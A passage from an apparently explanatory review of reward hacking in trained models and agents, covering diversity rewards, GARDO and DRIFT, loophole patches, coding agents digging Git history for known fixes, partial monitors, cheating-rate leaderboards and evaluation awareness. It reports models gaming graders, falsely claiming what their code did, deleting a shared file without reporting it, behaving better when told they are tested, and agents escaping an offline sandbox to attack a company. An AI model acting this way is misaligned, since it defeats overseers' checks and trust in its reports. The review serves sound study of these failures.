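Chen and colleagues then tried a relevance filter, which multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response so that off-topic text would earn less. After correctly working out how many hours Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, the model invented and solved a new problem about how long Bobby walks his dog. The new problem got past the filter because it shared a name and a style with the prompt. The filter relocated the exploit from irrelevant padding to padding that looks relevant.

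The exploit did not occur with the reward model, because it scored the entire response. An unrelated problem at the end lowered the quality score, so the model could no longer collect the diversity reward without that penalty. The change in quality scoring seems to be the decisive difference, since the diversity reward was the same as in the first attempt.

A reward model penalizes padding, but a large enough diversity reward can outweigh the penalty. Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the identity matrix, the term in their formula that keeps the reward for variety within bounds. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.1 makes the reward gap between a copied response and a completely different one about 4.5 times as large. On general instructions, responses then became much more varied, but their average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. A reward model can also have exploitable errors,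 which an exact check of the final answer avoids.

Cutting off each response at its final answer before computing the embedding would also stop this kind of padding. But an outcome reward doesn't check the reasoning before the answer either, so the model might put its irrelevant text there instead. Chen and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards are inherently vulnerable when combined with other objectives. They give examples of the exploit but don't report how often it occurred.

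### GARDO and the quality of images

Image generators offer better evidence on suppression, because researchers can train a model on one score and check its images with others. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks. In the first, the model had to draw legible text, such as a shop sign with a given name, and a text-recognition program determined the reward. In the second, called GenEval, a program checked whether the image had the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

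Both rewards leave out most of what makes an image good. With plain GRPO, the model scored well on the tasks but produced noisy images with blurry backgrounds.

GARDO makes three changes. It penalises departures from the original model only for the roughly 10 percent of images with the most suspicious scores, meaning those that rank much higher on the task reward than on two separate quality scores. It regularly replaces the original model in this penalty with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the penalty doesn't hold back progress. And it multiplies the advantage $A_i$ of each image by a diversity factor:

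$$A_i' = \begin{cases} A_i\, d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0,\\ A_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The factor $d_i$ is the distance between the embedding of image $i$ and that of the most similar other image in its group of 24. It applies only to positive advantages, so images with below-average task rewards gain nothing from being unusual. An image with an exact duplicate has a factor of 0 and gets no credit. Distances between images for the same prompt are usually well below 1, so the formula mostly works by withholding credit from similar images, although He and colleagues describe the factor as amplifying varied ones.

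The table shows HPSv3, a score that predicts human preferences and was not used in training, along with the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Training | Text: task reward | Text: HPSv3 | Text: diversity | Objects: task reward | Objects: HPSv3 | Objects: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
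| GRPO with ordinary penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity factor | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO restored much of the lost quality without lowering task reward. On the text task, its HPSv3 score returned to the original model's level. On the object task, the score was still somewhat lower, so GARDO only partly suppressed reward hacking. An ordinary penalty on all images gave the best HPSv3 scores but much lower task rewards after the same amount of training.

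Most of the recovery didn't need the diversity factor. Compared with plain GRPO, GARDO without it achieved about two thirds of the full improvement in HPSv3 on the text task and three quarters on the object task. He and colleagues report five quality scores for each task, and in eight of the ten comparisons, more than half of the improvement came without the diversity factor. The two exceptions were both on the object task. (Two of the five scores, Aesthetic and ImageReward, also help decide which images GARDO penalises, so they are not fully independent checks.)

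GARDO had a similar result with a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT. It raised HPSv3 on the object task from 5.66 to 12.17, but diversity rose only from 11.78 to 14.57, far below the original model's 21.84. Image quality can therefore recover while most of the lost variety does not.

The diversity factor did no visible harm and probably helped somewhat. Its separate effect is hard to judge because the table doesn't include a version with only the diversity factor or show how much results vary between runs. HPSv3 is also a trained model rather than a panel of people, though training did not directly reward the model for exploiting it.

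### DRIFT and the trained reward

DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, rewards diversity more directly. Each image earns a bonus for its average distance from the others in its group, measured with DreamSim, an embedding model designed to match human judgments of similarity. DRIFT also generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones to remove outliers, and it adds random noise to the prompts during training.

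Liu and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged under certain conditions. But their own calculation reduces it to a bonus for the diversity of the final image. The usual guarantee requires every final state to have the same potential, while this bonus depends on final states having different potentials. The researchers recognise that the model might exploit the bonus by producing strange, low-quality images, so they cap it to limit the gain.

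DRIFT scored higher than GRPO on both reward and diversity when Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore, a model of human preferences. DRIFT reached a normalised reward of 0.92 and a DreamSim diversity of 0.57, compared with 0.59 and 0.38 for GRPO. The original model had a diversity of 0.75, so DRIFT reduced the loss of diversity but didn't prevent it.

However, these figures can't show that DRIFT suppresses reward hacking, because quality is measured by the same reward the model was trained on. A rise from 0.59 to 0.92 could mean better images, more effective exploitation of PickScore, or both. The paper warns that training on PickScore may make a model produce more sexual or otherwise unsuitable images even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. A model that did this in many different ways would score well on both reward and diversity. A simple check would be to score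 images from the PickScore-trained model with HPSv2, the paper's other reward, and images from the HPSv2-trained model with PickScore.

Liu and colleagues also report the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of images is from the original model's images. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore, the distance was 22.1 with DRIFT, 23.7 with GRPO and 18.1 with GRPO plus a penalty. This measure doesn't settle the question either, since a model can move away from the original by improving.

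The size of DRIFT's diversity gains depended a lot on the measure. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, DRIFT scored 37 percent higher than GRPO with a penalty on DreamSim, the measure used in training. It scored 30 percent higher on a similar measure with different embeddings, but only 3 percent higher on an estimate of the number of distinct kinds of image and 1 percent higher on how much of the original model's range it covered. Mild exploitation of the similarity measure would produce this pattern, though the measures may just capture different kinds of variety.

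Parts of the method other than the diversity bonus also contributed to the gains. In separate tests, training on a selection of similar images instead of every image generated raised DreamSim diversity from 0.47 to 0.58 and the reward from 0.54 to 0.73. Adding noise to the prompts raised the diversity measures by 3 to 15 percent and the reward by 11 percent. Liu and colleagues found that the full combination worked best.

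### Paying for each step of progress once

When an agent fails at the end of a long task, training discourages its useful steps along with the mistake. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give such agents partial credit in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*. Many steps in a failed episode are repetitive, so they had to decide how to handle the repeats.

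For each task, the agent plays eight episodes. If at least one succeeds, the method takes the longest successful episode as a reference. A separate language model then rates the similarity $M$ between steps in the failed episodes and steps in the reference, from 0 to 1. A failed step that matches the next uncredited step of the reference with a similarity of at least 0.6 earns

$$\alpha\,\frac{M - 0.4}{1 - 0.4},$$

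where $\alpha$ is 0.5 for household tasks. A similarity of 0.9 therefore earns about 0.42. Each reference step pays only once per failed episode, and the credit can only move forward through the reference. If the successful episode has 12 steps, a failed one can earn at most 6 points, even if the agent opens the same fridge forty times.

This is close to an extreme form of reward decay, except that a step gets no reward merely for being new. It must resemble part of a success, and each part is rewarded only once. A slightly altered repeat still resembles the same part, so trivial variations, which get around many other similarity measures, should be of little use.

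Xu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model. They added it to GiGPO, the refinement of GRPO that Çağatan and Zhao also used.

| Version | Success rate on all tasks |
|---|---|
| GiGPO alone | 86.7 ± 1.7% |
| Each reference step pays once | 93.7 ± 4.1% |
| Reference steps can pay repeatedly | 90.1 ± 1.6% |
| Steps matched strictly in order of time | 90.4 ± 2.0% |
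| Shortest success as reference | 91.7 ± 2.7% |

Withholding credit for repeats seems to have helped, but with three runs per version, a difference of 3.6 points could easily be chance. The other two changes to the design lowered success by about as much. The evidence is a little stronger for tasks in which the agent has to put away two objects. Success on these fell from 90.9 to 77.8 percent when repeats could earn credit, perhaps because agents earned it by handling the first object again instead of moving on to the second. On some simpler tasks, crediting repeats made no difference or went with slightly higher success.

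Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to inflated rewards for repetition, but they don't report how often agents repeated themselves in each version. Agents that could earn repeated credit still did better than those trained with GiGPO alone, so they can't have spent most of their time repeating themselves to collect it. This may be partly because the credit goes only to failed episodes and leaves the reward for success intact.

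"Progress" is also a loose term for what the method rewards. By default, the program goes through the failed steps in an order based on the length of their text rather than on when they happened, so the agent can earn credit for the right steps in the wrong order. Going through them in strict chronological order gave worse results.

The method did not clearly improve results in mathematics or programming. Xu and colleagues suggest that their similarity model can't reliably distinguish correct derivation steps from subtly wrong ones. The method also assumes that the successful episode is a real success. If the agent had earned its reward through an exploit, the method would reward failed episodes for following the same path.

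### Does the definition of a repeat predict exploitation?

The methods differ in what they count as a repeat and for how long they remember it.

| Method | What counts as a repeat | How long it counts | Reported exploit of the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus of Song and colleagues | Same final answer to the same question | All of training | None, with the answer left out of the update |
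| Penalty within groups of Song and colleagues | Same final answer to the same question | One group | None |
| Chen and colleagues, outcome reward | Similar embedding of the whole response | One group | Irrelevant padding |
| Chen and colleagues, with relevance filter | Same, weighted by similarity to the prompt | One group | Padding that looks relevant |
| Chen and colleagues, reward model | Similar embedding of the whole response | One group | None |
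| GARDO | Similar to the closest other image | One group | None |
| DRIFT | Similar to the other images on average | One group | None, with a capped bonus |
| Xu and colleagues | Matches a step of a success that has already paid | One episode | None, but lower success if repeats pay |

The definition of a repeat doesn't by itself predict which rewards the models exploited. Chen and colleagues used the same embeddings with an outcome reward and with a reward model, and padding appeared only with the outcome reward. How long repeats count doesn't explain the difference either, because they counted for one group in both cases.

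A better predictor is whether the model can change what the similarity measure responds to without affecting its task reward. It could do so under the outcome reward by adding text after the answer, but under the reward model the extra text also affected the quality score. When Song and colleagues count final answers, the model has to change the answer that the task reward checks, so on a question it can already solve, a new answer is usually wrong. The same explanation fits ACES, the puzzle generator described earlier, which added comments that changed the skill labels but not the code. It also fits the Pokémon agent that watched the water, since the animation changed the screen without affecting the agent's other rewards.

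GARDO is harder to explain. A text-recognition program ignores the background of an image, so a model could in principle earn a higher diversity factor with bizarre backgrounds. Yet the quality scores didn't fall when He and colleagues added the factor. Only images with above-average task rewards can benefit from it, but that rule probably isn't the full explanation. A similar rule would not have stopped the padding, which followed correct answers. The penalty on suspicious images may have kept the backgrounds reasonable, but confirming this would require testing the diversity factor alone. The predictor is based on a handful of cases and was not fixed in advance, so it needs testing on new ones.

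It also applies only to exploits of the bonus. If the task reward is flawed, a diversity reward can favour exploits even when both rewards depend on the same text. Mathematics questions usually have one correct answer, so a model that always solves a question gives the same answer every time. If a flawed judge accepts many kinds of nonsense, a model can earn more diversity reward by varying its nonsense than by answering correctly.

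Suppose such a judge gives a reward of 1 for the correct answer and accepts each of eight nonsense answers 70 percent of the time. The training program multiplies the within-group penalty by a weight $c$ and subtracts it directly from these rewards. In groups of eight, a model that always gives the correct answer averages $1 - 0.875c$. A model that picks one of the eight nonsense answers at random averages about $0.7 - 0.109c$, with a smaller penalty because its answers seldom match.

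The correct answer earns more without the penalty, but the nonsense answers earn more once $c$ exceeds about 0.39. A model that used only one of the nonsense answers would still earn less than the honest model at any weight, so the penalty would discourage using a single exploit but reward using all eight.

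## Observations: what agents do after a loophole is closed

Researchers who discover an exploit usually close it. What their agents do next is evidence about one premise of the relocation claim, that an agent denied one exploit will find another. This could happen during training, if learning reinforces whatever exploit is left, or within a single session, if a trained model tries something else when its usual exploit fails. These observations don't test novelty bonuses or fading rewards, because researchers rarely respond to an exploit with either.

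### Patches in StarCraft II and hide-and-seek

The StarCraft II agents mentioned earlier, which let enemy shields regrow so they could damage them again, each controlled one unit in small battles.

Dharna and colleagues write that after the researchers patched this exploit, the agents broke the simulator. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them. The game then handed their units to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which was fairly good at fighting. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the experiments, recalls that rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

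This may not be a case of relocation, because the order of events is uncertain. Foerster places the escape in "the first experiments", which ran without the extra rewards for damage. The shield exploit depended on those rewards, so agents trained without them had no reason to use it. The two exploits may have come from different reward functions, in which case no agent switched from one to the other.

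The sequence is clearer in a hide-and-seek game. At first the playing area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then learned strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways with boxes or climbing over walls with ramps. Later, the agents found new exploits. The seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps out through the outer walls, where the seekers couldn't use them.

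Closing an exploit didn't prevent later ones, but the agents didn't simply swap one for the next. The original exploit always won the game for the hiders. Once it was gone, each team's progress gave the other a reason to try something new, which is more pressure than most agents face. The original exploit had only ever hurt the seekers, who were the ones that discovered box surfing.

Sometimes no new exploit is reported after a loophole is closed. In a robot-grasping task, people judged the robot by watching video clips, and the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, and Dharna and colleagues mention no further exploit. They still conclude that a system will break out of its intended limits whenever doing so gets it to its goal. That conclusion is too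 strong, because a collection of surprising cases can show only that agents sometimes do this.

### Coding agents that keep looking

Developers train coding models on bugs from real software projects. The model has to fix each bug, and its reward depends on whether a set of tests passes. Since the bug is real, someone has usually fixed it already, and that fix may still be on the machine in the project's saved history. Copying the fix passes the tests just as well as working one out.

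Models have often hacked rewards. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a review in which Cursor, a coding tools company, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. An auditor model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of the successful attempts. The testing organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a different set of tasks.

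*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for it. The models searched the project's history for the fix and inspected the storage behind that history, where the version-control program Git can keep files that the history no longer lists. They also searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. How far and how often they searched varied by model, but most of the searching happened on the hardest problems.

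This supports the premise quite literally, because the models kept moving on to new places when the obvious one was empty. But only the attempts moved, since there was no answer to find. A model could pass the tests only by some other means, and the main problem for the designers was wasted effort. That holds only if they have closed every route. According to MIRI, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answers online. It failed in 16 runs, but in two others it found and decoded them.

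Gui calls the searching a shortcut learned in training environments that leak the answer. This is plausible, given that fewer than 200 examples of cheating were enough to make several of Khalifa and colleagues' models cheat. The concentration on hard problems also matches Lyu and colleagues' finding that their model exploited its judge only on problems it could rarely solve. But neither finding rules out that a model learned to search from human text, since human programmers who are stuck also check whether someone has already fixed the bug.

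One could test Gui's explanation by training two copies of a model, one in leaky environments and one in hardened ones, and counting how often each searches. If Gui is right, designers should harden the *training* environments. Searching would then take time and never earn reward, so ordinary training should gradually discourage it without a special rule for fading rewards.

### When a monitor closes only some loopholes

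Developers can't always remove a loophole, so some use a monitor, a program that reads the model's attempts during training and penalises the hacks it recognises. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. They cite some models that learned hacks too subtle for a judge to catch and others that tricked judges by impersonating them.

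Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds 30 percent of the time and earns 1 point when it does. A hack always earns 1 point unless the monitor catches it, in which case it earns nothing. If the monitor catches one kind of hack 90 percent of the time and another kind 20 percent of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, the first hack 0.1 and the second 0.8, so training will favour the second hack. To make honest attempts the best option, the monitor would have to catch more than 70 percent of *every* kind of hack that the model might find.

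As the model switches from the first hack to the second, the share of attempts that the monitor flags falls from 90 to 20 percent, although the model hacks every time. Someone reading only the monitor's record would also conclude that hacking had declined. The switch is relocation in the strict sense, and it happens because the penalty lowers the reward for some exploits but not others.

Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that confines what a model learns from hacks detected by a monitor to a separate set of parameters, instead of penalising those hacks. The developers delete these parameters after training. In the experiments, this also prevented hacks that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the task. A likely reason is that detected and undetected hacks draw on much the same skills, so what the model learns from both ends up in the deleted parameters. If the result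 holds up, it is an example of suppressing reward hacking without a list of every exploit. However, the experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

### How often frontier models cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results, on December 1, 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over the scenarios.

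In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) uses "cheating" to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table lists nine of the 20 models. The figures for the GPT and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan directly and the others from Faisal.

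| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences between scores mean little, but chance can't explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and one dishonest run out of five in a single scenario would be enough to produce a score of 0.8 percent. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

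Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest, although it says it pays for its public tests itself. It keeps the test items private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but a model may still detect that a scenario looks like a test.

### Claude Fable 5.2: fewer shortcuts, but still false claims

In November 2026, a few weeks before the tracker appeared, a researcher had tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark made up of honeypots, environments with a deliberately planted shortcut. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports an average cheating rate of about 10 percent, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. In almost every environment, Fable 5.2 didn't cheat at all. (The same two models tied on Gray Swan's test, so how they compare depends on the test.)

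Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice at first took the remaining cases for mistakes by the automatic grader. A closer look showed that the model had falsely claimed its solutions used certain numbers, when the code contained slightly different ones that changed what the solutions did.

peralice also gave the model an ordinary benchmark task whose scoring had a known weakness. Fable 5.2 exploited it by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the test measured and by tailoring its solution to the test cases. Overall, it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The large improvement was confined to the planted shortcuts.

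Fable 5.2 may also behave better when it knows it is being tested. peralice took a honeypot in which the model had cheated and added one line to the prompt to tell it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

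It is unclear whether the model's developers suppressed reward hacking, relocated it, or produced a model that is better at recognising tests. Open cheating fell while false claims seem to have stayed at about the level of Opus 5.5, so the total went down on these figures, which suggests that the false claims are not simply relocated cheating. Confirming this would require the same counts for Fable 5.1, because Opus 5.5 is not an earlier stage of the same model.

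It is harder to rule out that Fable 5.2 recognised some tests without being told. Suppose it realised that half of the unlabelled runs were tests, and cheated in 7 percent of those, as it did when told it was being tested. It must then have cheated in 61 percent of the rest to reach 34 percent overall. The cheating rate in ordinary use could therefore be much higher than the average on a test. However, the model may have read the added line as a hint that the user cared about honest work, in which case the drop from 34 to 7 percent shows that it follows instructions well.

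Anthropic measures how often its models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it. In 43 percent of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

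OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a similar concession about an earlier model. A note added in September states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Seeking reward in general

An agent that circles a lagoon has learned one trick, but a model could learn to work out what the grader will reward in any task and do that. Closing a single loophole would hardly affect such a model, since it would routinely look for the next one.

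A model's written reasoning about how it will be graded may be one sign of such a strategy. OpenAI calls this verbalized metagaming and devotes part of the GPT-6 Astra system card to it.

*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Fable 5.2 in which the model knew that the published answer to a question was wrong but expected it to match the answer key. The model reasoned that an honest answer would lose reward, and sometimes gave the published answer instead. N8 Programs argues that models that reason this way usually have benevolent motives, so the example may not show a desire for reward as such, though the effect on the answer is the same.

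More varied training could encourage general reward-seeking, because it can pay off in many environments while a narrow trick may work in only one.

As a simplified example, suppose developers run 100,000 training episodes in total. If they split these evenly across 10 environments, each gets 10,000 episodes, which may be plenty for the model to learn a trick that works only there. With 10,000 environments, each gets 10 episodes, so the model will seldom discover such a trick and practise it enough to adopt it. But a habit of trying to work out how the task will be graded can help in any environment, so the model practises it throughout all 100,000 episodes in both cases.

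Unlike a bonus for varied behaviour, adding training environments leaves the rewards within each existing environment unchanged. It changes which habits the model practises enough to learn, so it should work well against narrow exploits like the boat's loop, which would be useless in almost any other environment.

Novelty bonuses and reward decay would do little against general reward-seeking. A model with this habit might disable a test in one environment, copy a fix from the project's history in another and flatter a judge in a third. A similarity measure that compares actions would treat these as three different behaviours, and a novelty bonus would even reward the variety. For the habit to fade, the measure would have to recognise that all three serve the grader instead of the user. A program that could do this reliably would be more useful to developers as a monitor than as a way to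 count repetitions.

### The case that exploitation can fall

The low rates in the best models support the more optimistic reading that cheating can be reduced overall, not just relocated. A test that counts every kind of cheating over 25 scenarios comes close to measuring the total share of exploiting behaviour. A model that only swapped one kind of cheating for another would still score badly, provided the graders recognised both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 percent on the same test. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash is Google's cheaper line, so they are not directly comparable.

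These results also count against a simple version of the relocation claim, that a more capable model always finds another way to cheat. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are surely better at finding loopholes than Gemini 3.8 Flash, yet they used them far less often. The difference must come partly from what developers reward and how they train, though we can't tell from the scores which of their methods worked.

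In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. This happened months before OpenAI released the models with the lowest scores, so it doesn't contradict those scores. But it is a reason for caution, because it shows how far a system can go beyond the exploits that a test's designers would think to include.

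General habits can also help designers, because doing the task properly is a strategy that works across environments. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6 in every environment, and a tenth of the training environments contain a loophole worth 1. A model that always checks for loopholes and otherwise works honestly averages 0.64, so training favours checking. If the time and effort spent checking reduce the reward by 0.05 per task, the average drops to 0.59, and honest work without checking does better. With that reduction, checking raises the average reward only when more than one environment in eight has a loophole.

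Developers would then not have to close every loophole to discourage models from searching for them, and a model trained this way might not look even where one remained. But checking is likely to take less effort as models improve. If a model can notice loopholes with no effort, checking is worthwhile even if only one in ten thousand environments has one.
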